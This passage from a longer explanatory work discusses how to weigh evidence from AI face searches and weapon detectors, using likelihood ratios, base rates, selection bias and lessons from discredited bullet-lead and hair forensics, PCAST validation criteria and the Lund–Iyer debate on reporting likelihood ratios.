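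The search picked Dillon because his face resembled the culprit's, and anyone who remembered the culprit would tend to notice the same resemblance, so the lineup did not independently confirm the search. According to the lawsuit, police chose the other five men to look like Dillon, not like the man in the footage, so Dillon was likely to be the closest match to the manager's memory whether or not he was guilty.

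To combine two pieces of evidence, an investigator has to calculate the second likelihood ratio with the first piece already taken into account:

$$LR_{\text{both}} = LR_{\text{search}}\times\frac{P(\text{witness picks him}\mid\text{search hit, culprit})}{P(\text{witness picks him}\mid\text{search hit, not culprit})}$$

Suppose a witness picks the culprit from a lineup 70% of the time when he is present. If police suspect an innocent man for reasons unrelated to his appearance, the witness picks him 10% of the time, so an identification has a likelihood ratio of 7. If police found him through a face search, he looks much more like the culprit, and the witness might pick him 50% of the time, which lowers the ratio to 1.4.

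For an average hit from the million-face gallery, an identification with a ratio of 7 would raise the probability of a correct match from 4% to 24%. A ratio of 1.4 would raise it only to 6%. The witness's certainty does not solve the problem, because a strong resemblance can make an honest witness certain of a wrong match.

A lineup after a DNA search would have this weakness to a lesser degree. Balding and Donnelly argued that the order of an eyewitness identification and a DNA match should make no difference, as long as the two are independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for DNA, because a database search does not choose people by their faces. The assumption fails for a face search, where the order also matters. If the manager had picked Dillon from a lineup before any search, nobody would have chosen him for his resemblance to the footage.

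Evidence that didn't depend on the culprit's appearance would have been better. The lawsuit suggests that the culprit may have ordered through an app, which could have left a name, telephone number or payment record. Police could also have checked whether Dillon's phone had been near the restaurant. The licence-plate search was independent of the face search, but its result was only weak evidence of Dillon's innocence, since he could have travelled in somebody else's car or avoided the cameras. Comparing Dillon's forehead scar with the footage would still have relied on appearance, but it could have excluded him if the footage showed the culprit's forehead clearly enough.

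According to the amended complaint, there have been 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States after mistaken face searches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. The complaint also cites rules in Detroit and Indiana that now forbid arrests based only on a face search followed by a photo lineup.

### What a flag means after mass monitoring

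A face search usually begins with a known crime, so there is a culprit, though the gallery may not include them. Monitoring software may scan records when nobody knows whether there is anything to find. Suppose an insurer runs a fraud classifier on a million claims. It flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 0.1% of honest ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 900. The table shows how the meaning of a flag depends on how many claims are fraudulent.

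| Fraudulent claims in the million | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

An investigator who receives one flagged claim cannot tell from its score which row applies. The total number of flags does not help much either, because the insurer gets about 1,000 in each of the last three rows.

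Monitoring lowers the share of flags that are right when it takes in people nobody had reason to suspect. Scanning more records does not lower it by itself. If 1 claim in 10,000 is fraudulent, about 8% of flags will be right whether the insurer scans a million claims or ten million. If the insurer had previously run the classifier only on claims that its staff found odd, with fraud in 1 of every 10, 99% of the flags would have been right. The hit and false-alarm rates might also differ in that smaller group, so the insurer would need to measure them again.

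Software that looks for combinations of coincidences can seem much more reliable than it is. Pollanen describes a system that checks each person for 1,000 attributes, such as having been at particular places, and flags anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any one attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is about 3 in 10³⁵. But the system accepts any 15, and an innocent person matches five on average, so the chance of a flag is about 0.0226%. In a city of a million innocent people, the system would flag about 226 of them.

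If the city also contained one real culprit who was certain to be flagged, only 1 flag in 227 would be right. A prosecutor who multiplied 0.005 by itself 15 times would be calculating the probability of a result nobody had specified beforehand.

Such a system can also become much less reliable as it collects more data. In Pollanen's model, doubling the number of attributes to 2,000 while keeping the threshold at 15 matches raises the expected number of false flags from 226 to more than 80,000. With the original 1,000 attributes, raising the threshold to 20 would cut the expected number of false flags to less than one, but the system would then miss any culprit with 15 to 19 matches. Pollanen does not estimate how many culprits a higher threshold would miss. All these figures assume that one attribute matching does not make another more likely. In practice, a person who works near one place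 on the list may pass several others every day. Pollanen finds that such correlations make the system less reliable.

Repeated scans of the same person raise a similar problem. If the school's detector has a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors on different days are independent, an unarmed student has an 84% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a school year of 180 days. A record that the student "has triggered the weapon alarm before" would then be almost no evidence that the student is armed. The errors may not be independent, because a student who carries the same umbrella every day could set off dozens of alarms while most students set off none. Those alarms should not count as separate pieces of evidence against the student, since the same umbrella caused them all.

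### Incidents that come to light because the system erred

Suppose a weapon detector has issued 100,000 alerts with a score of 0.97, and 97% of them were right. The detector is calibrated at that score, yet 3,000 of those alerts were wrong. A lawyer could present all 3,000 errors in court without showing that the score was misleading. Likewise, the false alert over a bag of Doritos at Kenwood cannot by itself show that the reported score of 90% was misleading, and the record of alerts over two years is much better evidence.

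How investigators found an error determines what it can show about calibration. Suppose one side says that alerts scoring 0.97 are right 97% of the time, and the other says 90%. If somebody picked one of these alerts at random and it proved wrong, the error would favour the second account by a likelihood ratio of 3.3, because 10% of the alerts would be wrong if that account were true, compared with 3% if the first were. But if investigators opened the case because the alert was wrong, the alert they examined would be wrong whichever account was true, so the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the error would favour neither.

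A single confirmed error can still be strong evidence against a claimed error rate if the rate is so low that no error should have been expected. For example, if a vendor claims one error per million alerts and the system has issued only 1,000, the expected number of errors is 0.001. If the error was mistaking an umbrella for a weapon, it would also refute any claim that the detector never does so. Investigators therefore need to know how many alerts the system has issued to judge whether an error is surprising.

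Incidents can also give a distorted picture of which scores are wrong, because people are more likely to act on high ones. Suppose the detector produces 3,000 wrong alerts at 0.97 and another 3,000 at 0.60. If 10% of the alerts at 0.97 lead to a harmful confrontation but only 1% of those at 0.60 do, investigators will see 300 incidents with a score of 0.97 and 30 with a score of 0.60. About nine in ten incident files will show a score of 0.97, although the detector produced the same number of wrong alerts at both scores.

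The 15 known wrongful arrests after face searches came to light in much the same way. They show how a false match can pass through a lineup and lead to an arrest, but not how often searches go wrong, because the count leaves out searches that helped find the right person, searches that led nowhere and any wrongful arrests that never became public.

### Which cases could refute calibration

To test whether alerts with a score of 0.97 are right 97% of the time, investigators need a set of them chosen without knowing how they turned out. They could use 200 consecutive alerts with that score, or a random sample from the log. If 97% of such alerts are right, about 6 of the 200 should be wrong. The table compares this with the claim that only 90% are right.

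| Wrong alerts out of 200 | Likelihood ratio for "90% right" against "97% right" |
|---|---|
| 6 | 1/1,500 |
| 12 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 40,000 |

Twelve errors are twice as many as expected but barely distinguish the two accounts. With 20 errors, the claim of 97% would be very hard to defend. These ratios assume that the errors are independent, so 20 alerts set off by one student's umbrella would be much weaker evidence.

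Investigators also have to find out whether each alert in the sample was correct, including alerts that nobody complained about. If guards searched only 50 of the 200 people, investigators don't know whether the other 150 were armed. Guards tend to search the people who seem most likely to be armed, so counting only those 50 could make the detector look more accurate than it is. It would look less accurate than it is if investigators counted only the alerts that led to complaints.

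### Testing an idea that came from the incident

An incident is often the best source of ideas about what went wrong, but it cannot also test the ideas it prompted. After the false alarm at the school, an investigator might notice that it was raining and suspect that the detector mistakes wet umbrellas for weapons. The incident fits this idea because the investigator took the idea from it, and it would fit just as well if the rain had been a coincidence.

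The danger grows with the number of details an investigator considers. Suppose an investigator compares the detector's past errors with its correct alerts on 50 conditions, such as the weather, the colour of a coat and which hand holds an object. If none of the conditions matters, and each comparison is independent with a 5% chance of looking significant by accident, there is a 92% chance that at least one will look significant. If the investigator reports only that one, the result will look much stronger than it is.

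To prevent the same kind of selection bias, the National Research Council advised investigators in 1992 to use some of the DNA to find a suspect and the rest to test the match. Balding and Donnelly rejected this for DNA because the likelihood ratio already allows for the search, and because following the advice could waste good evidence when a sample was too small for further tests. Their objection is weaker here. In a DNA case, the possible sources are the members of a population, and only one of them left the stain. But nobody can list all the explanations an investigator might have thought of after seeing an umbrella in the rain, so it is very hard to give any one of them fair prior odds. Testing the explanation on fresh cases avoids this difficulty.

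Investigators should leave the incident out of the error rate even when they have few other cases. Suppose the log contains six alerts for people with wet umbrellas, and two were false, including the one under investigation. The error rate is 33% with the incident and 20% without it, though five cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Replaying the incident image with the raindrops edited out could still show whether they raised the score that morning, but finding out whether rain regularly causes false alarms would require images from other wet days.

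## What discredited forensic methods show about overstated findings

An investigator can rerun a detector on an image, confirm that it gave the image a score of 0.95, and still mislead a court about what the score means. Forensic laboratories made this kind of mistake for decades with bullet and hair evidence, and reviewers later read hundreds of trial transcripts to find out how often it happened. The figures for the school and for AI products in this section are invented.

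### Bullet lead: good measurements, bad inferences

When police had no gun to test, or a bullet was too mangled to show marks from the barrel, the FBI could compare the bullet's chemistry with that of a suspect's ammunition. Examiners took three samples from each bullet and measured the concentrations of seven elements, including antimony, arsenic and copper. For each element, they calculated the average and a range of two standard deviations on either side. If the ranges for two bullets overlapped for all seven elements, examiners called the bullets "analytically indistinguishable".

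The FBI asked for an outside assessment, and the National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) found that the instruments were the best available and the choice of elements was appropriate. The rule for declaring a match was weaker because examiners estimated the standard deviations from the few samples in each case, so imprecise measurements widened the ranges and made a match more likely.

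The FBI's written procedure, which examiners had apparently stopped following, allowed "chaining". For example, three bullets might have antimony ranges of 0.68% to 0.72%, 0.71% to 0.75% and 0.74% to 0.78%. The first range overlaps the second and the second overlaps the third, so chaining could put all three bullets in one group, although the first and third ranges do not overlap. Software that groups photographs of faces in this way could put two strangers together because both resemble a third person.

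The FBI put the chance of a false match between the lead in two bullets at 1 in 2,500, but the National Research Council thought the true rate could be much higher. To show how a match should count as evidence, the council assumed that bullets from the same batch of lead match 90% of the time and bullets from different batches match 1 time in 500. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.002, or 450, which is strong evidence that the two bullets came from the same batch.

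A match in lead composition is not strong evidence that two bullets came from the same box. A batch of uniform lead could make anywhere from 12,000 to 35 million small-calibre bullets, and 35 million would fill 700,000 boxes of 50. Manufacturers also added scrap to the molten lead and mixed bullets from different batches in bins, so one box could contain up to 14 compositions. A bullet might therefore differ from others in its own box and match bullets in hundreds of thousands of other boxes.

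The value of a match depended on where those other boxes went. Suppose all the bullets in a suspect's box came from one batch, and the alternative is that the crime bullet came from another box sold in the same town. With the council's illustrative match rates, the likelihood ratio depends on how many of the town's other boxes came from that batch:

| Share of the town's other boxes from the same batch | Likelihood ratio for "the suspect's box" |
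|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 431 |
| 1 in 10 | 9.8 |
| All | 1 |

Nobody could say which row applied. The council tried to find out how manufacturers distributed ammunition, but the data either did not exist or were confidential. It concluded that experts should not testify about the probability that a bullet came from the defendant, and should not mention boxes of ammunition at all.

Forensic examiners often overstated their findings. In the Texas case *State v. Earhart*, an FBI examiner put the likelihood that two .22 bullets came from the same batch at about 0.000025%, or 1 in 4 million, "give or take a zero". He later acknowledged that he had ignored the different types of .22 bullet, and that a batch could contain several hundred thousand bullets.

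In a federal robbery case, an examiner told the court that there were only two possibilities: either the bullets had shared a box, or they came from separate boxes that one company had produced on a single day. The appeals court wrote that the bullets had probably come from the box that police found in a car. The court left out the examiner's second possibility, although the company might have made thousands of boxes that day.

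The FBI's first press release about the council's findings emphasised that the FBI's instruments had passed the council's review, and added that the method had "continually withstood legal challenges". This was weak support for the method, because the council had found that defence lawyers rarely challenged it and that only the FBI appeared to use it in this way. A vendor makes a similar argument when it claims that a detector must be reliable because many schools have bought it.

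The FBI suspended its bullet tests and announced on September 1, 2005, that it would end them permanently. Critics had said the method produced many false matches, according to the Associated Press' *FBI drops questionable bullet tests* (2005), but the FBI (2007) said its main reason was that neither scientists nor manufacturers could definitively evaluate what a match meant. The FBI had used the method in about 2,500 cases since the early 1980s, and prosecutors had presented the results at trial in fewer than 20% of them.

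*Results of the FBI Laboratory's Evaluation of Compositional Bullet Lead Analysis Testimonies* (LeBeau, 2013) reports that a later FBI review found 150 of 232 transcripts of its examiners' testimony "inappropriate", although the laboratory still considered the foundation of the method valid. An examiner could fail the review without saying anything false, by not mentioning that many unrelated bullets would also match. The lawsuit over Robert Dillon's arrest alleges a similar omission about the other candidates in the face search.

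### Microscopic hair comparison

Hair examiners used a microscope to compare a hair from a crime scene with perhaps 50 hairs from a suspect. *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent* (Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues, 2023) explains that examiners looked at more than 20 characteristics and then decided whether the hairs were "consistent". Hairs from one head vary, and hairs from different people can look alike. Nobody knew how many people had hair consistent with a given crime-scene hair, so an examiner could properly say only that the suspect might be its source.

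In 2012 the FBI and the Justice Department agreed to review old cases with two outside groups, the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers. DNA tests had recently contradicted FBI hair examiners in the cases of three convicted men. The four organisations first agreed on written rules for what hair comparison could support. Reviewers tested the rules on 12 transcripts and then applied them to cases from before 2000 in which hair evidence had linked a convicted defendant to the crime.

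NACDL's *FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors in at least 90%* (2015) reported the first results. Examiners had testified against the defendant in 268 of the trials reviewed, and their testimony contained erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). Twenty-six of the 28 analysts had made such statements in testimony or laboratory reports. At least 35 of the defendants had received death sentences, and reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases. Nine of these defendants had already been executed.

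The 96% is a rate of overstatement, not of false matches. An examiner could exaggerate the evidence about a hair that came from the defendant, or describe a false match in careful words. Cole and colleagues point out that a 96% rate of erroneous testimony is compatible with any rate of false matches from 0% to 100%. They note that the organisations never published the transcripts or a full account of how reviewers classified them, so other researchers cannot check the figure.

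A 2002 study by FBI scientists gives some idea of how often the matches themselves were wrong. DNA tests showed that 9 of 80 hairs that examiners had associated with a particular person, or 11%, came from somebody else. The chance that an examiner would wrongly associate a stranger's hair with a suspect is a different figure, which could be higher or lower.

By 2018 the reviewers had found errors in 450 of 484 trial transcripts (93%), but in only about half of 1,729 laboratory reports. Cole and colleagues think pressure to win at trial is the most plausible explanation, though testimony is also longer than a report and gives an examiner more chances to make errors. The reports may also have come from different kinds of cases, such as those that ended in guilty pleas.

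### Three types of overstatement

The FBI review divided erroneous statements into three types, and each has a counterpart in what people say about AI scores:

| Type | Example from a hair case | Counterpart for an AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a unique source | Hairs were "similar enough" to say they had the same origin | "The system identified him" |
| Inventing a statistical weight | A 1 in 100 chance that the hair was not the defendant's | "A 93% match means a 93% chance that it is him" |
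| Citing experience as an error rate | Only two pairs that an examiner could not tell apart in 10,000 evaluations | "We have scanned ten million visitors and had two complaints" |

In the first type of overstated finding, the examiner rules out every other source of a hair after looking at hair from only a few people. A face search may compare a picture with millions of people, but the culprit may not be among them.

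Arnold Melnikoff, who directed Montana's state crime laboratory, made the second type of error in three cases that ended in exonerations. He put the chance that a head hair had not come from the defendant at 1 in 100, with no data to support it. He then used the same figure for a pubic hair and multiplied the two to get 1 in 10,000, although the characteristics of a person's head and pubic hair are not independent. An expert who multiplied the false-alarm rates for two frames of the same video would also be wrongly treating them as independent.

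Words can overstate the weight of a finding even when no number is given. The FBI reviewers also objected to an examiner who called it "only a very remote possibility" that a hair came from someone else. By that standard, "high-confidence match" is an overstatement too, unless somebody has measured how often such matches are right. Overstatement is easier with AI than it was with hair. Hair examiners had to make up a figure, but software prints one next to the result, and a reader can easily mistake it for the probability that the result is right.

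The third type is the hardest to recognise because the count may be accurate. FBI examiner Michael Malone told a jury in 1990 that in 10,000 evaluations he had found only two pairs of hairs from different people that he could not tell apart. But in casework an examiner usually doesn't know where a hair came from, and experience supports an error rate only if somebody checked the answers. If Malone had wrongly matched 500 hairs and nobody had discovered it, he could have given the same testimony. The vendor with two complaints has the same problem, since a visitor who walks through with an undetected knife will not complain.

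The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Case Review Guidelines for Transcript Review* uses similar categories. Under the guidelines, reviewers flag "match" and "identical", and also "unlikely" or "unusual" when an examiner uses them to strengthen a finding. Reviewers may excuse a statement if the examiner clearly explained its limits, unless it was an obvious overstatement. Several of the flagged examiners had admitted that hair cannot identify anyone and then called a coincidence unlikely. A vendor's disclaimer that a score "is not proof of identity" would likewise not excuse an expert who then treated the score as proof.

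Careful wording may not be enough to protect innocent people. Cole and colleagues examined 118 exonerations in which hair evidence had implicated the defendant. Examiners most often described the hairs as the same, similar, or "consistent with" each other, wording that the FBI review would usually have accepted. In exoneration cases with state or local examiners, 61% of the testimony was "appropriate" by the FBI's rules.

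These figures suggest that a true statement can mislead a jury that does not know how often it would also be true of innocent people. "The software flagged him as a possible match" has this weakness when nobody has measured how often the software flags innocent people. The figures cannot show how much a phrase influenced a jury, because the study has no comparison group of trials without hair evidence.

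### Valid in principle and valid as applied

*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), sets out two tests for forensic methods. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates. It has validity as applied if the examiner was able to use it reliably, did so in the case at hand, and claimed no more than the studies support.

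The school's detector has to pass two tests. The first is whether detectors of this kind can distinguish weapons from harmless objects at known rates. The second is whether this version, with this camera and these settings, did so reliably in the conditions of the incident. A detector that passes the first test can still fail the second because the camera was badly placed, and maintaining the camera well does not fix a detector that responds to the wrong thing.

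In one study of bite-mark comparison that PCAST described, 38 certified forensic dentists looked at photographs of 100 injuries and first decided whether each photograph contained enough evidence to say if the injury was a human bite. All 38 agreed on only 4 photographs, and at least 90% agreed on only 20. If experts cannot agree on what they are looking at, one expert's comparison of the mark with a suspect's teeth has little value as evidence, however careful it was.

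Some AI products could fail in the same way. Suppose a company sells software that uses an image of a visitor's face to score how hostile their intentions are. To calibrate the score, the company would need images of visitors whose intentions it knew. If it instead used the opinions of people who disagreed about most of the faces, a score of 0.95 would at best predict what those people would say.

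#### How test design changes an error rate

PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid in principle, but the method's error rates varied widely between studies. In a large study for the FBI, published in 2011, examiners wrongly matched 6 of 4,083 pairs of prints that came from different people. They called another 455 of those pairs inconclusive. Excluding the inconclusive pairs leaves 6 errors in 3,628 definite answers, or about 1 in 600.

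In a smaller study, the Miami-Dade police found 42 false matches among 995 definite answers, or about 1 in 24. Thirty-five of those may have been clerical errors. Leaving them out lowers the rate to about 1 in 137, but PCAST warned against doing so, because clerical errors also happen in real cases. A company that tests an AI system may similarly want to leave out errors that it blames on the operator or on a mislabelled image. Those errors should count if the rate is used to estimate how often people could be wrongly accused, because a false match can lead to an arrest whatever its cause.

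Early studies of firearms examiners often made the task too easy. Examiners knew that each bullet had come from one of the test guns they were given, so they could match the easy ones first and work out the rest by elimination. Four studies of this kind gave a combined false-match rate of roughly 1 in 5,000.

The Ames Laboratory, a US government research centre, then ran a study in which examiners judged each comparison separately and the right gun might not be present. The false-match rate was 1 in 66. A face-recognition test has the easier design if everyone in the test photographs is also in the gallery, because the software can then succeed by choosing the closest face every time.

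#### What to do with "inconclusive"

The Ames study also shows how much the results depend on how uncertain answers are treated. Each of 218 examiners made 15 comparisons of fired cartridge cases, 5 with cases from the same gun and 10 with cases from different guns. Examiners left two comparisons unanswered. The likelihood ratios in the last column compare "same gun" with "different guns".

| Examiner's answer | Same gun (1,090) | Different guns (2,178) | Likelihood ratio |
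|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1,075 (98.6%) | 22 (1.0%) | 98 |
| Inconclusive | 11 (1.0%) | 735 (33.7%) | 0.03 |
| No match | 4 (0.4%) | 1,421 (65.2%) | 0.006 |

The 22 errors give a false-match rate of 1.5% if inconclusive answers are left out, which is the 1 in 66 rate that PCAST used. For the same examiners and cartridge cases, the rate is 1.0% if inconclusive answers count as acceptable and 35% if they count as errors.

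Counting every inconclusive answer as an error seems unfair, since some marks are too poor to support a conclusion and an honest examiner should say so. But if the test accepts every inconclusive answer, an examiner could avoid errors by answering "inconclusive" on every difficult comparison. The test would then understate the error rate in casework if examiners felt more pressure to decide there.

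The likelihood ratios avoid having to choose. They also show that "inconclusive" was evidence against a match in this study, because examiners gave that answer about 33 times as often for different guns as for the same gun. This is partly because some laboratories do not let examiners rule out a gun of the right type from its marks alone. A jury that heard "inconclusive" might assume that the comparison favoured neither side, when it favoured the defendant.

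AI systems have equivalents of this answer, such as "image quality too low" or "refer to human review". Suppose a vendor tests its detector on 1,000 images of unarmed people. The detector wrongly reports a weapon in 10, refers 300 to a guard and clears the other 690. The vendor could report a false-alarm rate of 1.0% if it includes the referrals in the total, or 1.4% if it excludes them, but a school might care more that the detector failed to clear 31% of unarmed visitors. An investigator should ask for all three counts, separately for armed and unarmed people.

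### How forensic examiners and prosecutors replied

PCAST advised the Justice Department not to present several kinds of evidence, including firearms and hair comparison, until studies supported them. Its conclusions met strong resistance. The National Association of Attorneys General noted that judges might have to overrule precedent to follow PCAST's advice. Loretta Lynch, then attorney general, declined to adopt the recommendations on what courts should admit.

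Firearms examiners and prosecutors complained that PCAST had ignored a large body of research. In response, PCAST invited them to send studies it had missed and published an addendum (PCAST, 2017). It found no studies that changed its main conclusions. Many of the existing studies had the puzzle-like design, so the two sides were partly disagreeing about what counts as evidence.

The Justice Department went further in a 2021 statement, arguing that comparing patterns by eye is not a form of measurement, that no single set of design rules can establish whether a method is valid, and that researchers can learn about error rates in more than one way. The second point is reasonable, since a study can break one of PCAST's rules and still be informative. But studies with other designs still need cases with known answers, because without them neither an examiner nor a researcher can tell a correct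 match from an undetected mistake.

At an FBI symposium in 1985, a committee of hair examiners recommended some wording that the later review would have classed as erroneous, so the review judged some examiners in hindsight for following their own profession's advice. They are less blameworthy for that reason, but their testimony was no more accurate. The Department of Justice now says that hair comparison does not support claims of a unique source, a statistical weight or a zero error rate.

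### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI systems are much easier to test than human examiners. The Ames study needed 218 volunteers to make about 3,300 comparisons, while a detector could process 30,000 images overnight. If each image showed a different unarmed person and the detector raised no false alarms, investigators could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate in those conditions was below 1 in 10,000. Unlike a human examiner, the detector would not get tired or become more careful because it was being tested, and investigators could rerun an image with one detail changed.

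The third type of overstatement is harder to excuse in a vendor than in a hair examiner. Hair examiners cited their experience partly because they had little else to cite, but a vendor that relies on the number of complaints could usually have run a proper test instead.

Examiners' errors are also distributed differently from a detector's. Five of the 218 examiners in the Ames study made 20 of the 22 false matches, so a laboratory could have reduced the problem by retraining or replacing a few people. Every copy of a detector has the same weaknesses, and if it mistakes a certain umbrella for a rifle at one school, it will probably do so at the next. One good test can therefore reveal a fault at hundreds of schools, but the fault affects all of them until somebody runs that test.

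Hair comparison stayed much the same for decades, so a study of examiners in one year was relevant to the next. But a vendor may update a detector every month, and a test of the October model may reveal little about the September model that raised the alarm. Investigators can easily repeat the test on the September version, but only if somebody kept it.

Outside experts also need permission to run the detector. Reviewers of FBI hair testimony struggled to find transcripts that were 15 to 30 years old, even with the bureau's cooperation, according to The Champion's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*. An AI vendor facing a lawsuit may refuse access, citing trade secrets, or allow only its own tests. In its bullet-lead report, the National Research Council recommended that prosecutors disclose as much as feasible to the defence, including the measurements behind each match.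 For a detector, this would include the model version, the test images and every answer it gave, not just a summary error rate. Without such access, a court may have to rely on a vendor's assurances or an outside expert's guesses, much as courts once had to rely on a hair examiner's experience.

Even with complete access to the school's detector, investigators would not learn how many people bring weapons through that door by running it on more images. A similar gap ended the FBI's bullet-lead analysis, because measuring antimony more times would not have shown where the ammunition had been sold.

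## Reporting what a score supports

Once investigators have tested a detector and calculated a likelihood ratio for its score, they have to explain the result to people who weren't involved in that work. Reporting only the number can hide the choices behind it, but a jury may be unable to use a result that comes with a page of caveats. The school's figures in this section are invented.

Most specialists recommend reporting a likelihood ratio. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* lists organisations that endorse the approach, including the Royal Statistical Society and the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI). Vergeer notes that it is widely accepted in most of Europe, Australia and New Zealand, but only to some degree in the United States. Some critics want to keep likelihood ratios out of criminal trials. In *Algorithms on Trial*, Sallavaci quotes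 the complaint that the ratios "usurp the jury's function" and conflict with the presumption of innocence, and replies that the critics misunderstand both the presumption and the expert's role. A ratio of 19 leaves the jury's question open, because the jury still has to supply the prior odds. Whether a jury should adopt an expert's ratio at all is harder to settle.

### Whose likelihood ratio it is

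Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, raised this objection in the 2017 version of *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. Bayes' rule, they point out, tells one person how to update their own beliefs:

$$\text{juror's posterior odds} = \text{juror's likelihood ratio} \times \text{juror's prior odds}$$

If an expert gives jurors a ratio to multiply by their prior odds, the expert's ratio replaces each juror's own. The two statisticians find no basis for this substitution in Bayesian decision theory, which deals with one person's decisions, not with passing information between people.

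The two ratios can differ even if nobody has made a mistake. *Probabilistic Statements Regarding Weight of Evidence* (Lund and Iyer) lists choices that affect the result, including the relevant population, the statistical model and the reference data. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (Lund and Iyer, 2022) gives the example of a machine that tosses a coin eight times and gets five heads followed by three tails. Someone certain that the machine is fair gives the next toss a 0.5 chance of heads. Someone who began with no idea how often it produces heads says 0.6. A third person, who suspects that each toss depends on the one before, says about 0.3. All three have seen the same tosses, and none of their starting assumptions is obviously wrong.

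The effect can be large in forensic work. The 2016 version of *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* uses a textbook case that compares glass from a broken window with glass found on a suspect. To estimate how common such glass is, an analyst fits a smooth curve to measurements from 2,269 panes. Three amounts of smoothing gave likelihood ratios of 196, 184 and 72.

### A lattice of assumptions

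Lund and Iyer propose that an expert who reports a ratio should also show how far it moves under other reasonable assumptions. They demonstrate this with simulated fingerprints in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*. Software generated two prints from each of 10,000 imaginary fingers, and the researchers blurred and distorted one of each pair to resemble a mark from a crime scene. A matching program then produced similarity scores for 10,000 pairs from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. The researchers examined six scores:

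| Similarity score | What the simulated pairs showed |
|---|---|
| 6 | About ten times as common for different fingers |
| 13 | About equally common for both |
| 20 | About ten times as common for the same finger |
| 36 | The highest score for any pair from different fingers |
| 37 and 38 | No pairs from different fingers |

Dividing one observed frequency by the other gives a single ratio for each score, but other pairs of probability distributions also fit the counts acceptably well. Lund and Iyer therefore treated a pair as plausible unless its misfit with the counts was in the worst 5% of what chance would produce if the pair were correct. For each score, they looked for the highest and lowest ratios among the plausible pairs.

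The researchers repeated the search under increasingly strict assumptions, which they arranged in a lattice. The broadest assumption lets every score have any probability. The next allows only the smooth curves of kernel density estimation, with any bump width and any rescaling of the scores from a certain family. Two narrower versions each fix one of those settings. One uses the software's default width, and the other leaves the scores on their original scale. Stricter assumptions can only narrow the range of ratios, so the researchers call a chart of the ranges an uncertainty pyramid. It shows how much of an expert's precision comes from the data and how much from the assumptions.

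The curves failed the plausibility test when the researchers used the default width and the original scale together. This should worry anyone who relies on standard software, because that combination is probably the easiest choice for an analyst. For scores of 37 and 38, the plausible ratios had a lower limit but no upper limit, because the data contained no pairs from different fingers at those scores.

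The pyramid also leaves out a source of uncertainty that may be larger. The researchers assumed that everyone agreed the simulated prints were the right comparison, although the researchers themselves call that choice subjective and influential. The school's detector has an equivalent uncertainty, because the calibration images may not resemble the image from the incident.

A small version of the exercise is possible with the school's calibration set, in which 380 of 5,000 armed people and 20 of 5,000 unarmed people scored 0.95. The ratio is 19, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 30 from the counts alone. It also depends on which scores the expert groups together:

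| Scores that the expert treats as alike | Armed | Unarmed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.95 | 500 | 40 | 12.5 |
| 0.95 only | 380 | 20 | 19 |
| 0.95 to 1.00 | 4,380 | 30 | 146 |

The last grouping is hard to defend, because in the same data, scores above 0.95 are much stronger evidence than 0.95 itself. But a reader who saw only "likelihood ratio: 146" could not know that the expert had grouped the scores this way.

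### The reply, and what both sides accept

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to “Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence”*, call the objection a straw man. They agree that jurors must use their own likelihood ratio and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has ever recommended replacing that ratio with an expert's. In practice, an expert gives a ratio and explains the data and assumptions behind it, the lawyers cross-examine the expert, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies the figure. They also deny that a likelihood ratio has a "true value" from which an expert's figure could deviate, because the ratio describes what somebody knows.

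A lawyer in Australia used the 2017 argument in court 11 days after its publication. Gittelson and colleagues' deeper worry is that such challenges will lead experts to abandon the ratio and return to flat statements such as "identification", which rest on just as many judgments but hide them. They also think that varying the statistical model, as in the fingerprint example, often captures only a small part of the real uncertainty.

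Lund and Iyer answered in 2022 that many writers implicitly encourage jurors to use the expert's ratio in place of their own, by telling them that the expert's job is to supply the ratio and never mentioning that they need their own. They compare this to telling people that they should have coffee and that your job is to make it, then bringing them a cup and expecting them to make their own. They also quote a 1992 article by Bernard Robertson and Tony Vignaux, which advises an expert to tell the court that "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson later signed the reply by Gittelson and colleagues, so the claim that nobody had suggested the substitution is hard to defend.

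The 2022 paper also works out what a careful juror would do. Suppose an expert declares an identification, and the juror knows only that the expert says this more often when it is true than when it is false. Under one simple way of expressing that ignorance, the statement has a likelihood ratio of 2. The juror then learns that in validation tests the expert declared an identification in 95% of true cases and 5% of false ones. The juror's ratio rises towards 19, but how close it gets depends on the number of tests:

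| Tests of each kind | Juror's likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 20 | 10 |
| 100 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 18.6 |

On this account, an expert's ratio is a kind of score, and its meaning depends on how well the expert's method has performed on cases with known answers. Few jurors will do the calculation, but a sceptical juror who asks "How often are you right?" is reasoning in much the same way.

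Both sides accept that a rational person updates their beliefs with a likelihood ratio, that jurors need not adopt the expert's ratio, that experts should disclose their assumptions, and that testing other assumptions is good practice. They disagree about whether the expert should present one figure as the best summary. Gittelson and colleagues say the expert should, with supporting information. Lund and Iyer argue that choosing one model from several plausible ones is not a matter of expertise, and that performance data should come first.

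An AI detector is easy to test in bulk, so investigators can largely satisfy both by reporting the counts, the ratio calculated from them, and the range of other defensible ratios.

### How the amount of data caps the claim

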